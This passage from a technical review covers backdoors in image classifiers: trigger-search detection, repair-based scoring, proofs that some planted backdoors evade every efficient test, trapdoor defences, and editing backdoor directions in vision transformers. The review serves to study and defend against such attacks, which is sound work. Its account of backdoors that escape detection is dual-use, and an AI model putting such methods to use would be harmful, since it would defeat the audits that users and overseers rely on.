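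Searching every pair of source and target classes would avoid this problem, but it takes 90 searches instead of 10 for a ten-class model and 1,806 instead of 43 for a 43-class traffic sign model. It also creates more chances to find natural backdoors. On the 20 CIFAR-10 models, Tao and colleagues found natural patches for single pairs of classes with an average ASR of 94.52%.

When a backdoor has many target classes, the search may easily find a small perturbation for each one, but small norms are then no longer unusual within the model, as happened in Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign test. In an all-to-all backdoor, every class is a target, but the trigger sends images to each class from only one other class, so a universal search may not find a small perturbation for any of them. Having several triggers for the same target matters less in principle. If each trigger works alone on images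 of all classes, each gives an upper bound on the smallest perturbation needed to reach the target, and the lowest bound applies.

### Comparing success rates or features instead

One reply to these problems is to stop relying on the norm. Lukas and Kerschbaum start by repairing a copy of the model. They fine-tune it on a small set of trusted images, in a way that keeps its parameters and accuracy similar but moves its internal representations away from the original ones. They expect this to remove a planted backdoor and leave most ordinary weaknesses in place. For each class t, they then search for a trigger that minimises

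L( f(x′), t ) + L( f_r(x′), y )

Here f is the original model, f_r is the repaired model, x′ is an image x with the candidate trigger added, y is the correct label of x, and L is the classification loss. The trigger must make the original model classify images as t, while the repaired model still classifies them correctly. An airplane-like pattern should fail this test because it makes both models misclassify images.

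The score for each class is the attack success rate (ASR) before the repair minus the ASR after it. A trigger whose ASR falls from 98% to 4% would score 94 percentage points, while a class feature whose ASR falls from 96% to 93% would score 3. The formula in the paper subtracts the repaired model's accuracy on triggered images, which would give a planted trigger the lower score. The researchers presumably meant to subtract the repaired model's ASR.

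Lukas and Kerschbaum measured how well this score separates backdoored from clean ResNet-18 models, again using the AUROC.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 AUROC | ImageNet ASR | ImageNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100% | 0.76 | 97% | 0.97 |
| Adaptive patch | 100% | 0.73 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Adaptive blend | 94% | 0.65 | 56% | 0.95 |
| Adversarial pattern | 98% | 0.68 | 46% | 0.55 |
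| Reflection | 38% | 0.70 | 74% | 1.00 |
| WaNet (warp) | 29% | 0.65 | 20% | 0.63 |

The results for reflection triggers support the method, since their large norm can hide them from Neural Cleanse. In separate tests with patch triggers, the new score also separated the models better than Neural Cleanse did at every number of poisoned images tested. But the CIFAR-10 figures are modest, and the ImageNet comparisons with patches used only three models per setting.

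Neural Cleanse had done much better on CIFAR-10 in *Universal Soldier*, where the poisoning rate was 1%, ten times the rate in the first three CIFAR-10 attacks in the table. A lower rate might leave a weaker shortcut. However, Lukas and Kerschbaum found that once the ASR was close to 100%, poisoning more images hardly improved detection, so the poisoning rate is probably not the whole explanation.

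The method depends on the repair removing planted backdoors but not natural ones. Results from Tao and colleagues make this plausible. They applied fine-pruning, a repair designed for planted backdoors that removes neurons rarely active on clean images and then briefly retrains the model. It left the ASRs of natural patches unchanged. Other repairs affect both kinds of backdoor. When the researchers retrained a model on triggers generated during training, the ASR of natural patches fell from 94.99% to 26.93%. Using that model as the repaired copy would make natural backdoors look planted, because their success rates would also drop sharply.

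A second reply is to compare features, since images with a planted trigger often form their own cluster in a network's internal activations. Activation Clustering, a method that looks for such clusters, could not separate images with natural triggers from clean ones in the ImageNet models that Tao and colleagues tested. Another method, STRIP, overlays an image with many clean images and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it tends to with a planted trigger. STRIP also missed at least 20% of the images with a natural patch in 17 of 20 models. The researchers suggest that natural triggers blend in with clean images because they consist of features the model has learned from such images.

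This difference could in principle show whether a small trigger is natural or planted, whatever its norm, but the tester has only the pattern that the search recovered, which often barely resembles the planted trigger. Using features doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms either, as the results for feature-based detectors in *BAN* show.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A better search might find some of the backdoors that current methods miss. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient test could detect certain backdoors, if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

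Their main results concern classifiers with two classes, labelled −1 and 1. A dishonest trainer delivers a backdoored classifier h̃ and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that the model puts in the other class:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x), with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm A can tell h̃ from a classifier h that came from honest training. Formally, the difference

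|Pr[ A(h̃) = 1 ] − Pr[ A(h) = 1 ]|

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in a size parameter n. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

The results differ in their assumptions, the models they cover and what the tester can see.

| Assumption | Models covered | Tester's access |
|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | models from any training procedure | the model's outputs for chosen inputs (black-box) |
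| Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case | random Fourier features: one hidden layer of cosine units with random weights | everything, including weights and training data (white-box) |
| The planted clique problem is hard on average | ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random weights | everything (white-box) |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and digital signatures depend on such functions. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid with many dimensions, and some encryption meant to withstand quantum computers is based on them. The planted clique problem is to find a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network. None of these hardness assumptions has been proved, but breaking either of the first two would also undermine widely used cryptography.

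For random Fourier features with d input coordinates, the secret change alters at most about d^ε coordinates and has an L2 length of at most about d^ε, where ε can be any positive number. Ordinary adversarial perturbations can need a length of around √d. With a million coordinates and ε = 0.1, d^ε is about 4 and √d is 1,000, though these formulas describe how the lengths grow with d rather than their exact sizes. The same change works on every input, so it is a universal perturbation.

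The definition covers efficient norm tests, so the theorem rules out one that reports small norms noticeably more often for backdoored models than for clean ones. The smallest universal perturbation may be far smaller in the backdoored model, but the norms that an efficient search finds will look the same in both. The same limit applies to tests based on success rates or internal features, since the theorem covers every efficient algorithm with the stated access.

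The black-box result doesn't directly cover Neural Cleanse, which uses the model's gradients. But Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for the same backdoor, no efficient method can find an input on which the backdoored and original models disagree, even with the full description of the model. Any perturbation that a gradient search finds must therefore have the same effect on the original model. A tester who examines the model's structure might still notice the backdoor, because the researchers didn't try to hide it there.

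These results don't mean that the backdoors in the earlier experiments are undetectable, since norm tests have found many of them. Goldwasser and colleagues also think that backdoors planted by poisoning the data are probably detectable. The trainer in their results controls more than the data, and in the white-box results manipulates the random numbers used in training. The white-box results also cover only networks with one random hidden layer, not deep image classifiers trained by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether white-box undetectable backdoors can survive gradient descent.

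Goldwasser and colleagues also consider averaging the model's outputs over random noise added to each input, a defence that doesn't require detection. Inputs closer together than a chosen distance σ then get nearly the same output, so a secret change much smaller than σ has little effect. The user has to know roughly how large the change could be, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

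## Whether adversarial perturbations follow the trigger

A backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class, but an ordinary adversarial attack may fool the model in another way. To test whether attacks use the shortcut, researchers have counted how often untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class, end in the target class. They have also compared the activations of adversarial examples with those of triggered images. Papers from 2020 and 2022 found that attacks were strongly biased toward the shortcut, while two from 2026 found that they often did not use it.

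### Trapdoors that attract attacks

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, turned the shortcut into a defence. The owner of a model plants a backdoor, called a trapdoor, for each class that needs protection. An attacker who searches for a small perturbation into that class should then find the trapdoor, and the owner can recognise the resulting image by its activations. The method has four steps:

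1. Choose a pattern of random noise for the class and blend it into part of the image at a strength of 0.1, so that no pixel changes by more than a tenth of the full range.
2. Train the model on clean images with their correct labels and on trapdoored images labelled as the protected class.
3. Average the activations of many trapdoored images just before the softmax layer, which produces the class probabilities. This average is the trapdoor's signature.
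4. For each new image, compute the cosine between its activations and the signature of the class that the model predicts. Flag the image if the cosine exceeds a threshold.

To protect one class, the researchers used a 6 by 6 square in the bottom right corner. To protect all classes, they gave each one its own set of five small squares in random places. They then attacked the models with six methods, including projected gradient descent (PGD), and aimed every attack at a protected class. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that the defence detected at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean images.

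| Dataset | One class protected: PGD | Lowest of six attacks | All classes protected: PGD | Lowest of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 94.1% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 93.8% | 98.1% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 96.4% | 100% | 94.0% |
| YouTube Face | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | 94.8% |

As a control, Shan and colleagues ran the same attacks on a traffic-sign model without a trapdoor. Cosine similarity to the signature did not clearly separate adversarial examples from clean images in this model, so adversarial examples don't resemble the trapdoor pattern by default.

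The control does not rule out that the activations are similar only because the predicted class is the same. The trapdoored model assigns adversarial examples and trapdoored images to the same class, and activations just before the output depend heavily on that class. They might therefore be similar even if the attacks relied on different features from the trapdoor. But in the traffic-sign model, signatures from any layer after the first two convolutional layers still detected more than 96% of adversarial examples. Earlier layers are less closely tied to the final prediction, so this result makes it more likely that the attacks and the trapdoor rely on the same features.

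Planting a trapdoor also changed which perturbations worked. When the researchers computed targeted adversarial examples on a clean model and tried them on its trapdoored counterpart, at most 3% succeeded. The trapdoor may not account for all of this, because targeted examples often transfer poorly between separately trained models.

An attack can reach the protected class without using the trapdoor, although standard attacks rarely did so. Shan and colleagues prove that an image whose features are close enough to those of a trapdoored image will very probably be classified into the protected class. They acknowledge that they do not prove the converse, that every successful attack produces such features. Nicholas Carlini offered to test the defence and designed two attacks that map out the trapdoor's signature and search for perturbations that avoid it. These attacks broke the basic version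 of the defence, using up to 10,000 optimisation steps.

These experiments also used only targeted attacks. The results show how an attack moves an image into a class the attacker chose in advance, but not whether an untargeted attack would move it into the same class.

### Untargeted attacks that end in the target class

Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) tested untargeted attacks in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. They planted WaNet backdoors in CIFAR-10 models, using each of the ten classes as the backdoor's target, and sampled 10,000 adversarial examples. Whichever class was the target, the models classified more than 40% of the adversarial examples as that class. A clean model spread its adversarial examples roughly evenly over the nine wrong classes, with about 11% in each.

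Using all ten targets rules out that the attack just prefers one class. Such a preference would be even harder to square with the all-to-all results, where adversarial examples from each class were mostly classified as the next class, as triggered images are. Mu and colleagues report the same tendency with blended triggers, with a trigger made of faint stripes, and on traffic signs.

They also measured how far adversarial examples lie from triggered images in the network's last convolutional layer. The table compares adversarial examples made on a clean model with those made on the backdoored one.

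| Trigger | Distance, clean model's examples | Distance, backdoored model's examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 135.91 | 78.18 | 42% |
| Blended | 124.22 | 75.09 | 40% |
| Input-Aware | 40.42 | 28.66 | 29% |
| WaNet | 48.13 | 15.85 | 67% |

Mu and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples and triggered images activate the same neurons. The distances only partly support this because they were measured at the layer just before the output. As with the trapdoors, sharing a predicted class would bring the images closer together at that layer, however they came to be classified that way.

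A repair experiment provides some further support for the idea that adversarial examples act like triggered images. If they do, training the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels should weaken the backdoor. On Tiny ImageNet, this training, followed by more training on clean images, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of a BadNets trigger from 99.89% to 1.65%. Fine-tuning on clean images alone left it at 99.26%. For the blended trigger, though, both procedures reduced the ASR to about 1%, so that result doesn't show whether the adversarial examples helped.

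The 40% figure is hard to compare with later results because Mu and colleagues chose the adversarial attack's settings separately for each type of backdoor. A larger perturbation budget can change which class the model assigns to the attacked image.

### What the theorem guarantees

Mu and colleagues also offer a proof for linear models. They assume that the trigger adds a fixed vector P to every image and that the model classifies the clean training images correctly by a wide margin τ. Let r be the adversarial perturbation, r_P its component along the trigger, and K the number of classes. The theorem gives a lower bound on the share of the perturbation's length that lies along the trigger:

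|r_P| / |r| ≥ (√2 − 1)·a / √( (√2 − 1)²·a² + (a + b)² )

with a = ℓ|P|² and b = √2·K / (exp(τ) + K)

The left side is the absolute cosine between the perturbation and the trigger. The statement of the theorem doesn't define the factor ℓ, but for a positive ℓ the largest possible value of the bound doesn't depend on it. The term b is always positive and only makes the bound smaller. As the margin grows, b approaches 0, a cancels, and the bound approaches

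0.414 / √(0.414² + 1) = 0.383

The theorem never guarantees a cosine above 0.383 (an angle of 67.5 degrees). If b is as large as a, the guarantee falls to 0.20.

Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.383 would be a strong connection between the perturbation and the trigger. But it would be much too low for the paper's description of them as "very similar", because only 15% of the perturbation's squared length would lie along the trigger. The true cosine may be higher, since 0.383 is a lower bound. In the earlier linear example, the cosine was 0.997.

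The bound can't apply to every kind of attack either. Suppose the trigger is a nine-pixel patch and an L-infinity attack changes every pixel of a 32 by 32 image by the full budget. Even if the attack moves all nine trigger pixels in the trigger's direction, its cosine with the trigger is at most √(9/1,024), or about 0.09, because most of the perturbation lies outside the patch. The theorem therefore presumably concerns perturbations measured by L2. An L-infinity attack can exploit a patch trigger without resembling it, which is a reason to compare activations instead of pixels.

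The theorem also assumes that the trigger adds the same vector to every image, so it doesn't cover WaNet, the source of the 40% result.

### Models in which attacks avoid the target class

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports almost the opposite result on CIFAR-10. Its experiments applied untargeted PGD (20 steps, L-infinity budget of 8/255) to ResNet-18 networks backdoored with BadNets, blended, WaNet and Input-Aware triggers. The target class was among the least common predictions for the resulting adversarial examples. For WaNet, only 1.03% were classified as the target class, compared with more than 40% in the experiment by Mu and colleagues.

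The paper's explanation is that untargeted PGD crosses the nearest decision boundary, and that for most images the backdoor's region is not the nearest one. When the researchers aimed PGD at the target class instead, with the same budget, it succeeded on 98% of images for BadNets, 97% for blended triggers and 99% for WaNet. It succeeded on only 22% for Input-Aware, but this rose to 94% with a budget of 32/255.

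These high rates don't prove that targeted PGD used the backdoor, since Shan and colleagues measured roughly the same success rates with and without trapdoors. For this reason, *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* also introduces an attack that steers the activations towards those of triggered images.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) report a larger set of comparisons in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and passes information between them, whereas a ResNet slides small filters over the image. The researchers downloaded backdoored models from a public benchmark and ran five steps of untargeted PGD on 3,200 clean images per model, again with a budget of 8/255. The table shows the share of the resulting images that each model assigned to the backdoor's target class, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix.

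| Trigger | CIFAR-10, 1% poisoned | CIFAR-10, 10% poisoned | CIFAR-100, 1% poisoned | CIFAR-100, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 14.2% | 19.6% | 0.6% | 7.6% |
| Blended | 21.0% | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| WaNet | 11.4% | 37.6% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| SSBA | 16.8% | 15.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| BPP | 32.2% | 20.5% | 28.9% | 41.5% |
| TrojanNN | 18.3% | 17.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Even spread over wrong classes | 11.1% | 11.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

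On CIFAR-10, the WaNet result at a 10% poisoning rate is close to what Mu and colleagues found. On CIFAR-100, most shares are very small, but BPP is the clear exception.

If attacks were spread evenly, each class would receive 1% of them on CIFAR-100 and 10% on CIFAR-10. WaNet's target class receives 4% and 40%, so it attracts attacks about equally on both datasets relative to an even spread. But this baseline is unreliable when there are many classes. Karayalçin and colleagues found that in the CIFAR-100 models with BadNets and WaNet triggers, PGD sent about as many images to some other classes as to the target class. Someone looking for the backdoor in this distribution couldn't have identified the target class.

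A similar caution applies to some of the CIFAR-10 results. For blended, SSBA and TrojanNN triggers, the share of attacks that ended in the target class stayed between 16% and 21% whether 1% or 10% of the training images were poisoned. Perhaps a similar share would end there in any of these networks, even without a backdoor. Running the same attack on a clean vision transformer would settle this. For WaNet, however, the share rose from 11.4% to 37.6% as the poisoning rate increased, as one would expect if the backdoor caused it.

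The benchmark models also vary a good deal. On Tiny ImageNet, an SSBA model with a 10% poisoning rate assigned 69.5% of adversarial examples to the target class, while one with a 5% rate assigned only 3.8% to it.

### Entering the target class by another route

An adversarial example can be classified as the target class without using the backdoor. To test whether adversarial examples use it, Karayalçin and colleagues compared activations in each layer of the transformer's summary token, which collects information from the whole image and determines the prediction. They defined the backdoor direction as the average shift in activations that the trigger causes, and confirmed that it controls the backdoor by steering models along it and removing it from their weights. They then measured the cosine between this direction and the activation shift that PGD causes for each image.

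The next table gives average cosines for models with a 10% poisoning rate. In each cell, the first number is for adversarial examples that entered the target class, and the second is for those that entered some other class.

| Trigger | CIFAR-100, layer 7 | CIFAR-100, layer 11 | CIFAR-10, layer 7 | CIFAR-10, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.29 / −0.02 | −0.02 / −0.03 | 0.35 / −0.10 |
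| WaNet | 0.72 / −0.18 | 0.73 / −0.06 | 0.21 / −0.17 | 0.23 / −0.08 |
| BPP | 0.84 / 0.21 | 0.87 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.18 | 0.59 / 0.12 |

For WaNet and BPP on CIFAR-100, adversarial examples classified as the target class had clearly moved along the backdoor direction by the middle of the network, while those classified as other classes had not. This is better evidence for a shared mechanism than the distances in the last layer, because the movement appears well before the final classification.

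In the BadNets models, by contrast, the two groups are indistinguishable in layer 7. They differ only near the output, where any image classified as the target class would move somewhat in the same direction as a triggered one. Karayalçin and colleagues therefore attribute most of the late similarity to the shared prediction. So the 7.6% of attacks on the CIFAR-100 BadNets model that reached the target class don't seem to have used the backdoor.

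The WaNet results on CIFAR-10 are the most relevant to the claim by Mu and colleagues. More than a third of adversarial examples were classified as the target class, but their average cosine in layer 7 was only 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Given this spread, some probably followed the trigger closely while many others did not. Counting images in the target class can therefore overstate how often attacks use the backdoor.

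The cosines are meaningful only as comparisons between the two groups. In the first layer of the CIFAR-100 model with an SSBA trigger, for instance, adversarial shifts had an average cosine of about −0.6 with the backdoor direction, whichever class the images entered. This value doesn't distinguish the target class from the others, even though it is much further from zero than would be expected for random directions.

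### A linear example with a third class

The earlier linear example had only a source class and a target class, so every successful attack had to end in the target class. Adding a third class shows why an untargeted attack may miss the backdoor. Let x₁ be the class feature and x₂ the trigger pixel, as before, and let x₃ be a feature of the third class. The backdoored model gives these scores:

source class: 0

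target class: 12·x₂ − x₁

third class: x₃ − 0.25

In the clean model, the target class's score is just −x₁. The source image lies at (4, 0, 0).

| | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance to the target class | 4 | 0.33 |
| L2 distance to the third class | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Class reached by the smallest untargeted perturbation | third | third |
| Cosine between the smallest targeted perturbation and the trigger | 0 | 0.997 |

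The backdoor reduces the distance to the target class to one twelfth, but the smallest untargeted perturbation is the same in the clean and backdoored models because it leads to the third class, which is slightly closer still. A targeted attack on the backdoored model changes the input in almost exactly the same direction as the trigger.

The more classes there are, the more likely it is that at least one is closer than the shortcut. Suppose that each class other than the source and the target independently has a 5% chance of being closer. The shortcut is then the closest for 66% of images (0.95⁸) in a ten-class model, but for only 0.7% (0.95⁹⁸) in a 100-class model. Real classes aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the share can fall.

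The size of the budget also matters, because PGD doesn't stop at the nearest boundary but keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps. In the linear example, an L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.3 moves the source image to (3.7, 0.3, 0.3). The target class then scores −0.1 and the third class 0.05, so the model predicts the third class. With a budget of 0.35, the image moves to (3.65, 0.35, 0.35), and the model predicts the target class, which scores 0.55 against 0.10 for the third class. The target class starts farther away, but its score rises much faster along the trigger, so it exceeds the third class's score once the budget is large enough. Two experiments on the same model could therefore give different results about where attacks go because one allowed slightly larger perturbations.

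### Why the experiments disagree

The number of classes probably explains much of the difference between the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results. Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the pull towards the target class is largely limited to datasets with few classes. But the number of classes can't explain the 1.03% in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, which also comes from CIFAR-10.

The trigger's visibility relative to the attack's budget explains some of the differences between triggers. A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel change by about 0.03. A white BadNets patch can change a dark pixel by nearly 1, about 32 times the budget, and a pattern blended at 0.2 can change a pixel by up to six times the budget. PGD can't reproduce either trigger within its budget. WaNet and BPP make subtler changes, and they are the triggers whose backdoor direction PGD followed on CIFAR-100. Shan and colleagues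 also designed their trapdoors to be faint. Mu and colleagues found that perturbations tended to move images towards the target class with blended triggers, but they adjusted the attack for each backdoor, and a larger budget may explain this result.

Visibility doesn't explain the conflict over WaNet, where both papers used a form of ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. An obvious possible explanation is the strength of the backdoor. The WaNet trigger had an ASR of 99.50% in the model of Mu and colleagues, but only 60.29% in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. If the model responds to the trigger only part of the time, its shortcut is probably longer or missing for many images. In the vision transformers, the WaNet share rose with the poisoning rate, which is consistent with this explanation.

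But a weak backdoor can explain only part of this result. Without any shortcut, adversarial examples spread evenly would still land in the target class about 11% of the time, about ten times the 1.03% that the paper reports. The BadNets trigger in the same experiments had an attack success rate of 97.30%, and few adversarial examples landed in the target class there either.

The low share may have more to do with the class than with the backdoor. The target was always class 0, airplanes, and those networks may rarely mistake other images for airplanes. If the clean version classified only 0.5% of its adversarial examples as airplanes, 1.03% would be an increase. The paper gives the distribution of classes only for backdoored models, so we can't tell whether planting the trigger raised or lowered the share. Class 0 was more common in the CIFAR-10 vision transformers, where it was also the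 target and received at least 11% of adversarial examples in every model.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* also trained its networks differently, starting from weights trained on ImageNet and fine-tuning for at most 20 epochs. Its ResNet-18 models classified about 79% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.15% for the WaNet model of Mu and colleagues. A less accurate model probably has more images close to the boundary with a similar class, such as cats near dogs, and an untargeted attack would then move those images into the similar class more easily than through the shortcut. Starting from ImageNet weights may not be a problem in itself, since Mu and colleagues also did so for Tiny ImageNet and say they saw the same pull there, although their plots cover only CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

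Each of these explanations is plausible, but the two papers differ in too many ways to tell which matters most. Training WaNet models with both papers' recipes, attacking them with the same budget, and repeating the attack on clean counterparts would considerably narrow the possible explanations.

### Attacks that start from triggered images

Attacks in the opposite direction give more consistent results. Karayalçin and colleagues also ran 15 steps of PGD on triggered images to push them out of the target class. On CIFAR-100, roughly 20% to 50% returned to their original class, compared with the 1% expected if the images were spread evenly across classes. The highest figure is for TrojanNN, but the counts in the appendix imply only 5% to 11% for that attack. On CIFAR-10, between 60% and 71% returned for BadNets, blended, WaNet and SSBA triggers.

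These rates are lower than the 90% to 96% found earlier for CIFAR-10 with a search for the shortest L2 perturbation. The linear example suggests one reason. The triggered image, at (4, 1, 0), is an L2 distance of 0.66 from the source class and 0.71 from the third class, so the shortest path leads back to the source class. An L-infinity attack changes all the inputs together. With a budget of 0.6, it undoes much of the trigger by lowering the trigger pixel from 1 to 0.4, but it also raises x₃, and the image ends at (4.6, 0.4, 0.6), in the third class instead of the source class.

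The activations fit this account. In layer 11 of the CIFAR-100 models with a 10% poisoning rate, the average cosine between PGD's shift and the backdoor direction was −0.82 for BadNets images that returned to their original class and −0.70 for those that didn't. For blended triggers, it was −0.92 in both groups. PGD thus reversed the trigger's effect even when the image ended in a different class. Some reversal near the output is unavoidable, because an image can't leave the target class unless another class scores higher. But for WaNet on CIFAR-10, the cosines for the two groups were already −0.81 and −0.75 in layer 7.

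For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the reversal was weak in layer 7 (−0.19 and −0.15) and became strong only in the last few layers. A change of 8/255 per pixel is far too small to erase a white patch, so PGD must have cancelled the patch's effect inside the network.

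## The trigger's direction inside the network

The backdoor direction is the average shift that a trigger causes in a layer's activations. If φ(x) is the list of activations that an image x causes in a chosen layer, and π(x) is the same image with the trigger, the direction is

r = mean of φ(π(x)) − mean of φ(x)

where both means cover the same clean images. Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector d, which keeps the direction but not the size. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* computes d in the last layer before the class scores, which has 512 activations in a ResNet-18. Karayalçin and colleagues compute r in every layer of a vision transformer.

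The average shift r can be computed even if the trigger shifts each image's activations differently, so computing it doesn't show that the backdoor works through a single direction. To test that, researchers move activations along r, or stop the network from using it, and check whether the predictions change as expected.

The average can also include more than the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) explains that when a trigger makes a language model refuse requests, the difference between the means largely measures refusal. In an image classifier, part of r may likewise represent the target class, since the model assigns nearly all triggered images to that class.

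### Why different patterns can cause the same shift

A ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 values of a small colour image to 512 activations, which means many different images must produce nearly the same activations. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* compares this to a hash function, which also maps many inputs to one output. Cryptographers design hash functions to make such collisions hard to find, but nothing in a classifier's training has that effect.

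For a small change v to an image, the shift in activations is approximately J·v, where J is a matrix of derivatives with 512 rows and 3,072 columns. At least 3,072 − 512 = 2,560 independent directions u satisfy J·u = 0. Adding any of them to v changes the pixels but leaves this approximate shift the same.

These patterns can differ in size as well as appearance. Suppose an activation is the sum of three pixel values. Brightening one pixel by 0.6 raises the activation by 0.6, and so does brightening all three by 0.2. The second change has an L2 norm of 0.35 instead of 0.6, and an L-infinity norm of 0.2 instead of 0.6.

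However, the matrix J varies from image to image, so a pattern that causes the right shift in one image may not do so in another. Clean models also have fewer activations than pixels, so the same argument applies to them and to shifts towards any class.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* claims in its abstract to prove that backdoor training inevitably creates alternative triggers, which are different patterns that activate the same backdoor. Its argument assumes that the trigger shifts most images largely along d, and that this shift raises the target class's score much more than the other classes' scores. Both assumptions are plausible, but whether they hold in a given network has to be tested.

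### Moving clean images along the direction

To test the direction, the researchers took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. They left the pixels alone and changed the activations in the last layer before the class scores:

φ_α = φ(x) + α·s·d

Here, s is the length of the shift that the trigger would cause in that image's activations. (The printed formula omits s, but the text defines it.) At α = 1, the activations have moved as far as the trigger would move them, but along the average direction instead of the image's own. The average probability of the target class was about 7% at α = 0, about 90% at α = 0.6 and close to 100% from α = 1 to α = 1.5, the end of the tested range.

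The average shift is therefore enough to activate this backdoor. The smooth, S-shaped rise doesn't require a concentrated backdoor region, although the researchers take it as evidence of one. Only a linear layer and the softmax function follow the changed activations, so moving along d changes each class's score at a constant rate. Suppose the target class's score starts 5 below the correct class's score, the full shift raises it by 12 relative to that score, and the other classes are negligible. The target probability is then 0.7% at α = 0, 20% at 0.3, 90% at 0.6 and 99.9% at 1. Any direction that raises the score this much gives the same curve. In a clean model, the direction from the average image of another class to the average airplane might do so too, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

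Karayalçin and colleagues intervened earlier in the network, so the remaining layers processed the shifted activations. They used 33 vision transformers whose triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 90%. In each model, they chose the layer where steering improved most over the layer before. They added r to the activations of clean images, either in the summary token alone or in all tokens, including the image patch tokens. The table gives the share of images that the models assigned to the target class.

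| Dataset | Models | Trigger in the image | Direction added to summary token | Direction added to all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 59.3% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 62.1% | 87.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 89.0% | 99.5% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 67.6% | 93.7% |

Applying the average shift to all tokens worked almost as well as the trigger. In the first layers, though, this is close to adding the trigger itself, because a vision transformer turns pixels into tokens by a linear step. Immediately after that step, the average shift is exactly what the average pixel change would produce. Changing only the summary token is a stricter test of whether the network has combined the evidence for the trigger into one signal, and it worked on about two thirds of images.

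Reversing the backdoor was harder. Subtracting r from all tokens of triggered images raised the models' accuracy on those images from 2.1% to 53.8%. Subtracting it from the summary token alone raised accuracy to 21.3%. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that steering is often sensitive to its settings, which they did not tune.

### Removing the direction from the weights

Karayalçin and colleagues also changed the models permanently, by replacing each weight matrix W that writes to the tokens with

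W_new = W − r̂·r̂ᵀ·W

where r̂ is the backdoor direction scaled to length 1. This removes the part of the matrix's output that lies along r̂. If r̂ = (1, 0) and the original output is (3, 2), the new output is (0, 2).

Averaged over the 33 models, the ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The models classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly, and the researchers attribute at least part of the gap from clean accuracy to the way triggers distort the image. The edit supports the claim that the backdoor depends on a single direction better than the interpolation does, because it removes only that direction and leaves clean accuracy almost intact.

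The edit worked less well against blended triggers on CIFAR-100. In the model with a 5% poisoning rate, it lowered the ASR only from 99.5% to 53.9%. The ASR fell below 5% for every other attack, so the blended models account for most of the 15.9% average on CIFAR-100. A blended picture looks different in each patch of the image, so these models may use several directions to detect it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same edit removed the blended backdoor on CIFAR-10.

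The average clean accuracy also masks a loss of accuracy on the target class. The next table covers the CIFAR-100 models with a 5% poisoning rate. The last two columns give recall, apparently the share of the target class's own images that the model still classifies correctly.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
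| BadNets | 78.7% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 81.8% | 91% | 70% |
| Blended | 99.5% | 53.9% | 82.5% | 81.9% | 92% | 81% |
| WaNet | 75.8% | 0.0% | 71.4% | 70.9% | 75% | 14% |
| SSBA | 98.0% | 0.1% | 82.3% | 82.8% | 89% | 74% |
| BPP | 98.2% | 0.0% | 71.9% | 71.7% | 73% | 38% |
| TrojanNN | 99.7% | 0.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% | 90% | 0% |

The target class makes up only 1% of the CIFAR-100 test images, so a model can misclassify every image in the class and still keep nearly all of its accuracy. The TrojanNN model no longer recognised any of the class's images. Its ASR of 0% may therefore mean that the edit removed the target class along with the trigger. The SSBA result is more convincing, because that model still recognised 74% of the class's images and classified 73.6% of triggered images correctly.

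The trigger and the target class were easier to separate on Tiny ImageNet. At a 10% poisoning rate, recall fell from 92% to 88% for TrojanNN, from 94% to 90% for SSBA and from 94% to 70% for WaNet, with an attack success rate below 1% in each case. So the backdoor direction seems to contain some of the target class's features, but how much varies between models.

### Where the trigger appears in the network

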